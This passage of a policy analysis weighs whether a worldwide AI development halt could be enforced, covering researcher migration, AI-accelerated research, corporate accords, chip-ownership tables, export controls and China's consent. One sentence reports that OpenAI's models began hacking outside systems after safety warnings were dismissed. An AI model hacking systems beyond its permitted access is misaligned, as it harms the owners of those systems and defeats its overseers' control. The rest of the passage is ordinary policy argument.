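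Sheehan and Zhuang found the opposite pattern in a different group, 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The two studies differ mainly in whom they sampled. Johnston and Zegart looked at people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so it is unsurprising that most of those who had gone abroad came back. Because Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who already had a place in America, their result is better evidence about whether established researchers leave, and it suggests that few do.

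Many younger researchers, however, never go to America. Carnegie found that 69 percent of authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022. The share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who have returned home has also risen, from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent, according to The Economist.

Few American AI researchers move to China. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but it has only one American AI researcher for every 30 Chinese ones in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

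About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China. They make up about 12 percent of all the conference's authors. If they all returned to China, its share would rise from 41 to 53 percent. An alliance without China would therefore gain more coverage by attracting Chinese researchers than by shutting them out. The United States has been doing less to attract researchers from anywhere. Stanford HAI, whose data exclude China, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

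### Why people are harder to cover than machines

A government that seizes a chip takes its computing power away from the owner, but if it arrests a researcher, everyone can still use what that person has published, and former students can carry on the work. He Kaiming and colleagues developed ResNet, a design that made very deep neural networks practical, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, and developers all over the world use the design. Ideas also reach America from China through open models. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found Alibaba's Qwen models in 63 papers with authors at American organisations.

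Published methods also reduce the number of chips an outsider needs, and many of the researchers in the Carnegie study work on computational efficiency, model compression and similar problems. To keep its ceiling effective, a regime would have to restrict a good deal of ordinary computer science.

MIRI's proposed agreement would bar citizens and companies of member states from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or equipping banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such research would risk arrest. Members would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting hostile countries. Inspectors would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside selected organisations. The plan would also give whistleblowers protection and asylum, and offer former AI developers paid posts in safer research, which would make it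 more expensive for non-member states to hire them.

Paid posts for 5,000 people at $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies spend on AI infrastructure. Protecting whistleblowers would restrict people's freedom little, though companies would worry about their trade secrets.

The ban on teaching and publishing would harm science much more. The same methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train also make a medical model cheaper, and a professor might not know whether a lecture on compression was legal. Cautious universities would probably drop whole subjects. If members also strictly limited travel out of the country, they would undermine the offer of asylum, since a whistleblower has to be able to leave.

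States have restricted scientists' movements before, and sometimes regretted it. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist working in California, of being a communist, and they kept him in the country until 1955. He then went to China, where he led the missile programme. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets.

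The United States has mostly restricted entry. A 2020 presidential order bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers, and Carnegie lists tighter visa rules as a probable reason more Chinese graduates now stay at home. Sheehan and Zhuang describe customs officers searching researchers' devices and prosecutors bringing espionage cases that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. A research ban aimed at non-members would probably lead to more of this treatment if China were the main non-member. If China were a member, it would enforce the ban on its own territory, and the US government would have less reason to suspect every Chinese student.

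### If AI systems do the research

Human researchers may become less of a limit as AI takes over their work. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

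The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

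METR studied a company with some of the world's best researchers, who still choose the problems and judge the results. The findings are good evidence that AI speeds up experts, but much weaker evidence about whether a team without experts could use it to do the same work. An outsider would therefore still want to recruit a few people from a leading laboratory.

But if AI systems replace most researchers, an outsider will mainly need chips and a strong model to run on them. On the earlier illustrative figures, 32,000 H100s could run 100,000 agents, almost ten times the number of NeurIPS authors who work in China. The agents' experiments would have to share those chips, so the agents would get far less done than one would expect from their number. Members could slow the outsider down by refusing it access to their best models and guarding the weights. This would work better against a country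 with no AI industry than against China, whose companies already make strong models.

Automation would also make secret projects harder to discover through people. A project with 300 researchers has 300 potential whistleblowers, and inspectors can interview them or notice that they have stopped publishing. If 20 people and many AI agents could do the same work, the agreement's members would have to rely much more on finding the chips.

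## Whether to bind firms or states

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Belfield argues that governments could concentrate on the world's 5 to 10 biggest companies. The companies could also bind themselves by signing an agreement. That could be much faster than a treaty, which takes years and usually has to pass a legislature.

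### How many signatures it would take

The table adds owners one at a time, largest first, and then adds two groups. It assumes a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Signers | H100-equivalents owned | Running share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 42% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 55% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 66% |
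| Oracle | just over 1 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 75% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 | 78% |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 79% |
| The next 15 specialist AI cloud companies in the US and Europe | less than 850,000 together | at most 83% |
| All Chinese companies, official purchases only | about 1 million | at most 88% |

Three signatories would cover half the stock and seven would cover 78 percent, but each one after that would add very little. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 such companies combined. If so, those 15 own fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each on average. Reaching 90 percent would take every Chinese owner and about thirty companies outside China. Without the Chinese owners, it would take almost every other owner in the world.

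To cover 99 percent, the signers could leave out only 200,000 chips. Chinese companies' official purchases are five times that. If the remaining owners held 10,000 chips each, which is only a guess, the list would need about 200 more names. Some of these owners would be buyers of smuggled chips, who would have to admit it.

Smaller chip owners matter less if they can't work together. A company with 57,000 chips would need almost 17 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only seven weeks to reach 10^26. A high limit might therefore hold against small cloud companies acting separately, even if only the seven largest owners agreed to it. It wouldn't hold against China, whose government could pool the chips of many owners.

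The list of companies that use the chips is shorter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 at xAI. Together the five used 6.1 million, about 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably in operation, and OpenAI alone used about 11 percent. These shares assume that chips took three months to go from sale to operation. If they took six, the five used slightly more than half of the chips in operation.

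That share may grow. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. They would have two-fifths of the total after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. Ownership could instead become less concentrated. Nvidia reported that customers outside its five largest led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. In 2025 it earned 15 percent of its data-centre revenue from "sovereign AI", its name for projects that strengthen a country's own AI industry, mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain.

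### What each kind of company could enforce

| Company | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers, such as OpenAI | Refuse to start a forbidden run and guard the weights of existing models | Stop other developers, or stop its own staff from leaving to found one |
| Cloud companies, such as Microsoft | Check customers, limit how many chips each one rents and cut off violators | Reach developers that own their chips |
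| Chip designers, such as Nvidia | Build location checks into new chips | Change chips already sold, unless the owners agree |
| Suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML | Refuse to make chips or sell machines | Tell what a chip will do, or affect the existing stock |

Developers know most about their own training runs, including the reinforcement learning that an outside inspector could mistake for serving customers. But there are more possible developers than Belfield expected when he predicted ever costlier training runs. At $2 an hour for an H100, a price that Epoch AI uses to check its estimates, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Most of this year's Claude models used less computation than that. Hundreds of companies have the money for such a run, though not necessarily the skill, and most of them would not have signed any agreement. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion,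 which fewer companies could afford, so a list of developers is more useful at that ceiling.

Cloud companies are better placed to enforce a limit on others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A cloud company can measure how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, without reading any code, and it already needs those figures for billing. But a customer can split a training run among several clouds, so the cloud companies would have to compare records. Belfield suggests sending auditors anonymised usage reports. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run.

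The cloud companies also have a conflict of interest. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have their own AI laboratories. Epoch AI notes that Meta has no cloud division. Nobody outside Meta controls access to most of the chips it trains on. Like G42 in Abu Dhabi, a cloud company would also want new customers if its old ones stopped training. Chips can change users easily. SpaceX, for example, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. An agreement among developers alone could therefore free many chips for an outsider to rent.

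Nvidia could add location checks to all its new chips, but Google designs chips mostly for itself and Huawei would have no reason to copy the feature. TSMC and ASML have the most power over future chip supply but know the least about how people use the chips. They could refuse to supply an entire country or company, but they couldn't permit medical research and forbid a large training run on the same chips. ASML is already fighting an American bill that would limit its sales to China, so it is unlikely to volunteer for further restrictions.

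### What companies have signed

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted safeguards that the Biden administration had negotiated. Some of the promises involved outside scrutiny, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the promises didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

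The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a restriction. Each signer promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was among the first signers, and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether its models had crossed it. Most of the large American signers published their frameworks by the February 2025 deadline, but Zhipu did not.

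Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is less than 400 words long (New Vision, 2026, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls on what models can do, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duty.

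*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. Together they own about 6 million H100-equivalents, or 30 percent of the stock. The signers own about 39 percent, nearly all of it held by Google and Meta. All five leading laboratories signed, so the accord covers frontier developers much better than it covers chips. Nvidia's signature adds little to a restriction because none of the four layers concerns chip sales.

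In December the six companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene its board committee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. But the companies went from a one-page promise to a timetable in just over two months, which supports the claim that firms can move faster than states.

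Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without Google and Meta, the agreement leaves out more than a third of the world's chips and two of the five laboratories.

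None of these agreements limits the size of a training run or the capability of a model, so a company could keep every promise in the 2026 accord while training the largest model in history. The auditors could still be useful under a later restriction, since they would already know the companies' systems and could check whether the companies stayed within its limits.

### Whether promises between rivals would last

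An agreement among competitors to stop making better products looks a lot like a cartel. Competition law in the US and Europe forbids companies from agreeing to limit output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. If TSMC and ASML jointly refused to supply a particular developer, that could be an illegal boycott under the same laws.

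Governments can remove this obstacle. Around 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers with more than 90 percent of the European market to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because it judged that the savings for buyers and the environment outweighed the loss of choice. The US Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against competition lawsuits. But companies would need a government's help to use either route, so they would lose some of the speed that made a private agreement attractive.

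Commercial pressure is harder to remove. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Basu reports that, in a leaked prospectus, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down. If even his company has to grow this fast to satisfy investors, a promise to stop for years would be very hard to keep. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

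A halt might cost the companies less at first than these numbers suggest. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If every leading developer stopped training together, each could use the freed chips to sell more of its existing models, for which demand has exceeded supply. The pressure to resume training would return once a developer outside the agreement offered a better model. Customers would leave, and the signers' boards would have to explain why they were still keeping a promise they could break without penalty.

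Companies can also move, though less freely than the objection implies. OpenAI could shift its work to another country by renting data centers from different companies, but most of the companies big enough to serve it are American. Individuals can move much more easily. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a new company of that kind would not be bound by its founders' earlier promises.

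A pledge by companies doesn't bind governments. If the US military decided to train a forbidden system in its own data centres, OpenAI's signature wouldn't prevent it, and the US government might compel a company to help. The 2026 accord contains no promise about the government's own projects. Anyone who fears a secret state project more than a reckless company therefore has little reason to prefer an agreement among firms.

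### A home state behind the signature

Chip companies have seldom given up sales before a law required it. TSMC, Samsung and Nvidia obeyed American export rules but kept selling China whatever the rules still allowed.

A home state can fix several weaknesses of an accord among companies by punishing those that cheat, binding newcomers that never signed, and granting an exemption from competition law. Belfield proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. If the United States imposed this condition on its own companies, Microsoft and Amazon would have to comply whether or not they liked the accord. The companies would still be useful as the first to test the audits and record-keeping, but most of the coverage would come from American law.

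In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, also signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. A few signatures might cover much of China's computing power, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are among the largest owners of data-centre capacity of all kinds, according to CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half*. But Epoch AI treats all Chinese owners of AI chips as one group, so its data can't show how many signatures would be enough.

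The Chinese government already decides how many American chips each company may import, so it could probably enforce a limit on training if it wanted one. It could also order a company to break a promise made to foreigners, and American companies would have little power to respond. Oracle could stop renting cloud computing to ByteDance, and the November licensing rule already restricts such rentals, but neither measure would affect the chips in ByteDance's own buildings in China. An agreement with Chinese companies is therefore worth having mainly if Beijing has agreed to the same limit.

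## Whether control of chip supply can replace Chinese consent

If China refuses to limit AI, the United States and its allies could still restrict their own companies and use their control of the chip supply to keep China from overtaking them. Several former American officials and AI executives favour some version of this plan. Most of them want to slow AI down rather than stop it, which is much easier.

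### The case for going ahead without Beijing

The argument begins with the claim that chips matter more than any other input to AI. McGuire judges that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American edge rests on computing power alone. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* agrees, and expects the White House to tighten its controls once it takes the possibility of an AI arms race seriously.

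China has about a tenth of the world's computing power, and without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how far policy could widen the gap between the United States and China. The table shows the ratio of the computing power the United States would have to the computing power Chinese companies could use.

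| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stop smuggling, remote rental and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

A wide lead would give members room to slow down. Suppose a rival is 12 months behind and keeps up its pace. The rival catches up in 12 months if the leader stops, and in 24 months if the leader continues at half speed. If a chip shortage halves the rival's speed too, while the leader continues at half speed, the rival never catches up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic's chief executive wants about that much time, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two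 of safety research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that if superintelligence is near, the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability", because rivals would struggle to copy it quickly. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close, but argues that AI progress has levelled off. That claim was doubtful in February 2026, and the acceleration METR measured later that year contradicts it.

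The last step in the argument is that a weaker China would be more willing to bargain. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Washington to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

But Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. His argument is for slowing down under an American lead, and it doesn't show that controlling chip supply could enforce a worldwide ban. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese developers.

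### What Beijing has said and done

China has accepted at least one limit on the use of AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement didn't restrict the development of AI or provide for inspections.

Amodei's first essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

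Less than two weeks later, Xi visited Washington and told Donald Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise another exchange of views no later than November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place.

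Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These public statements suggest that a treaty lacks American consent at least as much as Chinese consent. But Xi's statement commits China to little, and the agreements announced in September do not limit what either country may build.

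China might one day ask for a ceiling because it is behind. If it expects the United States to reach superintelligence first, it should prefer a joint halt, which would remove that danger. But a halt would also preserve the American advantage in chips and bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. If Beijing thinks Huawei will eventually catch up, it has reason to wait.

Washington would also suspect that a Chinese proposal for restraint was a trick. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, wanted international inspection in place before it gave them up. The Soviet Union, which had none, proposed banning the weapons first while it continued to work on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The Chinese proposal would be much more convincing if it included inspections from the start.

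### Chips that China already has

Supply controls can't remove the chips already in China, roughly three million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. MIRI replies that the chips of a country outside the restriction gradually break down and become obsolete. At the failure rate Meta recorded, an unrepaired stock loses about 16 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, China's stock would take about 13 years to fall below 320,000, the number that can stay outside the restriction under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, even if China neither made nor imported another chip.

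Even this slow route fails if training methods improve by more than about 19 percent a year, because the safe number of chips then falls faster than the chips wear out, and the stock never drops below it. Rahman assumes a rate well above that, even under a regime that restricts research.

China is also making new chips, and about four months of Huawei's 2026 output would alone exceed the safe number. Tight controls would not solve this problem even in Rhodium Group's most favourable case, which leaves China with a seventeenth of US computing power. The United States may have about 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, if recent growth has continued. Even if that number never rose, a seventeenth of it would be 2.1 million, more than six times what a 10^27 ceiling allows.

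Supporters of supply control can reply that the most dangerous systems may need far more than 10^27 FLOP. A higher ceiling would then be enough for a while, if members could be confident about how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous system.

### Whether denial makes China self-sufficient sooner

Rhodium Group reports that former Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others believe tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry, while selling it chips keeps it dependent on American technology. This view fits the growth of Chinese toolmakers since the controls began and Beijing's own limits on American chips.

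Anthropic replies that China launched its Made in China 2025 industrial plan and its national chip fund years before the controls. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and denied that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling chips to China gives it more computing power without keeping it dependent. McGuire adds that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, its yearly output of computing power would be less than half of Nvidia's.

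Rhodium Group's estimates allow a rough test of Huang's argument. The assumption most favourable to him is that tight controls guarantee fast growth in Chinese chipmaking and open access guarantees slow growth. Even then, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies, and tight controls would give a wider gap in 2027. Chinese self-sufficiency is therefore a weak objection to a policy meant to preserve a lead until 2030.

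This objection is much stronger against a halt that has to last for decades. Every Chinese factory that becomes able to operate without foreign machines permanently weakens the controls that the halt still depends on.

### Whether members would restrain themselves

Even critics of Amodei accept that governments won't stop while a rival continues. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI on its own. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, also reject an American pause because it would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

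Supporters reply that a company can slow down a little without losing its lead, and Anthropic has begun to try this. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two 90-day waits would use up the whole six-month lead if all other work stopped, but the rule would let much of it continue.

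These delays count against the claim that nobody will slow down before China does, but they are far shorter than the halt MIRI wants. A country with a 24-month lead can't halt for 20 years and stay ahead unless its rival halts too.

MIRI also warns that the most cautious developers slow down under a partial agreement while the reckless ones continue. For anyone who fears losing control of AI more than losing to China, that could be worse than no agreement.

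### Inspectors need an invitation

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying an AI agreement requires some participation by the countries under inspection. Someone has to enter the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

If China said it was obeying a 10^27 ceiling, the United States couldn't confirm it from outside, because outsiders can miss too many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about four times the number that such a ceiling allows.

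Scher and Thiergart suggest that if strong export controls and very good security for model weights preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development by regulating its own companies, without inspecting anyone else's. They add that this might work only in the short term. The security condition is also hard to meet, since a single theft of weights could give China a frontier model it had not trained.

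Controls and inspections can also support each other. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections. But China's government would still have to agree.

### Sabotage and the risk of war

As a last resort, MIRI's plan would disable the hardware of a state that ignored the ban. It cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. China is a very different target from Iran because it has hundreds of nuclear warheads and the world's second-largest economy.

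To enforce a low ceiling by sabotage, attackers would also have to disable nine-tenths of China's stock, cutting it from about 3.1 million H100-equivalents to fewer than 320,000. That is equivalent to 34 data centres like Huawei's at Horinger, and Chinese factories would keep making replacements.

A cyberattack on one training run is more plausible. It could corrupt results or damage equipment without killing anyone, and the attacker might be able to deny it. But developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. Repeated attacks might delay a project by months, but its engineers would learn how to protect the next run, perhaps by disconnecting it from the internet and spreading it over more sites.

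A threat of sabotage could still deter China without anyone carrying it out. Beijing would have to believe that members would notice a forbidden project in time, could stop it and were willing to suffer retaliation. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a threat to bomb Chinese data centres is credible only if American leaders fear the project more than a possible nuclear war. If they feared superintelligence that much, they would probably have stopped their own companies first. MIRI also recognises that states may leave the agreement and join the race themselves if they doubt they can stop a project.

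China could make the same threat against American data centres. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) warns that as companies approach human-level AI, uncertainty about who is ahead could prompt either country to attack the other's data centres. If Beijing thought American companies were close to success with chips made in Taiwan, it might also act against Taiwan. The American AI industry depends so heavily on the island that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* urges Washington to persuade Beijing that Taiwan's stability is good for business.

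Mutual fear of sabotage might restrain both countries without a treaty. This would work best if each could see what the other was building, and they would then be close to having the monitoring that a treaty needs. Without that visibility, a false alarm could start a war.

Denying a country supplies can be dangerous even without sabotage. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan's leaders chose to attack while they still had reserves. AI chips are much less vital to China today than oil was to the Japanese navy, but that could change if the American and Chinese governments came to believe that whoever built superintelligence first would dominate the other.

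### How much each side can hurt the other

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Its researcher Daniel Carey traced chips through input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, and modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the two economies. A general breakdown in the chip trade would hurt both countries but, on this measure, would hurt China more.

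The estimate doesn't cover everything China could withhold in return:

- China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, and supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials.
- It makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, on which nearly all electronic devices depend. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from a commission that advises Congress, warns that losing them would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, including defence.

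Beijing has already used this leverage successfully. It announced much broader rare-earth controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met that month. In return, Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. If Washington couldn't sustain that rule, it may struggle to sustain a full blockade of chip supplies. Rhodium Group expects Washington to end up with a muddled policy somewhere between the firm's two cases, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

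Timing also favours China. A shortage of minerals or simple chips can stop factories within weeks, as the Nexperia dispute showed, while a ban on servicing ASML's machines would take a year or more to reduce Chinese output. Members would therefore suffer much of the harm from a confrontation before they saw the benefit. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic, but argues that mineral reserves, second suppliers approved in advance and targeted investment could greatly reduce China's leverage. A coalition that planned to tighten its controls would be wise to take these steps first.

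China's proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies would give it less leverage. AsiaOne reported in October that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them over the internet, and exempts technology that is already public. American developers could manage without most of what it covers. However, the draft would give Beijing the legal means to keep strong models inside China, and a joint agreement would need those means too.

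### A better bargain or less trust

The Cairo Review argues that American controls have blocked progress towards common safety rules, which need China's government and companies to take part. The response of China's commerce ministry to Amodei shows that Beijing can dismiss even a safety proposal as an attempt at domination when the proposal includes a demand for tighter controls.

Events in 2026 don't support the strongest version of this argument. The two governments agreed on an AI dialogue while most of the controls were in force. The Shenzhen meeting then went ahead even though Washington had filed its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies days earlier. But these talks produced only a dialogue and an incident channel. An agreement on inspections would require far more trust, so it could still fail.

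Chip controls are useful in a bargain only if Washington would relax them in return for something. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would trade chips for verified safety rules. Anthropic's stated aim, however, is to build and maintain a lead over the Chinese Communist Party. This suggests to Beijing that the controls would stay whatever it conceded, which would give it no reason to concede anything.

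Under a strict halt, chips would also be a poor reward, since China couldn't use them for the largest training runs. The United States could instead offer to stop its own companies. That offer matters most to China while the United States is ahead, which is the best argument that controls might lead to a better agreement. But being ahead also makes an American president less willing to give up the lead.

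### Keeping a lead, buying time and preventing a capability

Supply control can probably keep the United States ahead in computing power until at least 2030 without Chinese consent. Rhodium Group finds that the United States has at least three times as much computing power as China in every case, and tighter enforcement usually widens the gap. A lead in computing power helps the United States lead in AI but doesn't guarantee it, because Chinese companies can steal model weights or find better methods. The US government could pursue this lead without any AI restriction.

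Control of chip supply can also delay China's ability to train a dangerous system, though by less than one might expect. Suppose the system takes 10^29 FLOP to train with today's methods. A 90-day run of that size needs 32 million H100-equivalents, about ten times China's stock at the end of 2026. The table shows how long it would take before China could train the system, if Chinese factories added 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year and no chips wore out. The last column adds three million imported H200s a year, the number in McGuire's example.

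| Yearly improvement in training methods | No foreign chips | Three million H200s a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3 years 8 months | 2 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 3 months |

Blocking those sales gains 16 months if methods improve slowly and only five if they improve quickly. Members would get something like Amodei's extra year or two only if methods improved slowly, which may require limits on research as well as chips. This approach doesn't require Chinese consent, but members, including the United States, would have to slow their own companies during those months and use the time to make AI safer.

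Controlling chip supply can delay a capability in China if it needs far more computing power than China has, but better methods and Chinese chip factories will eventually close the gap. If China can already train the forbidden system, blocking new chips won't stop it. Members would then need Beijing's agreement, or would have to risk war to impose the ban by force.
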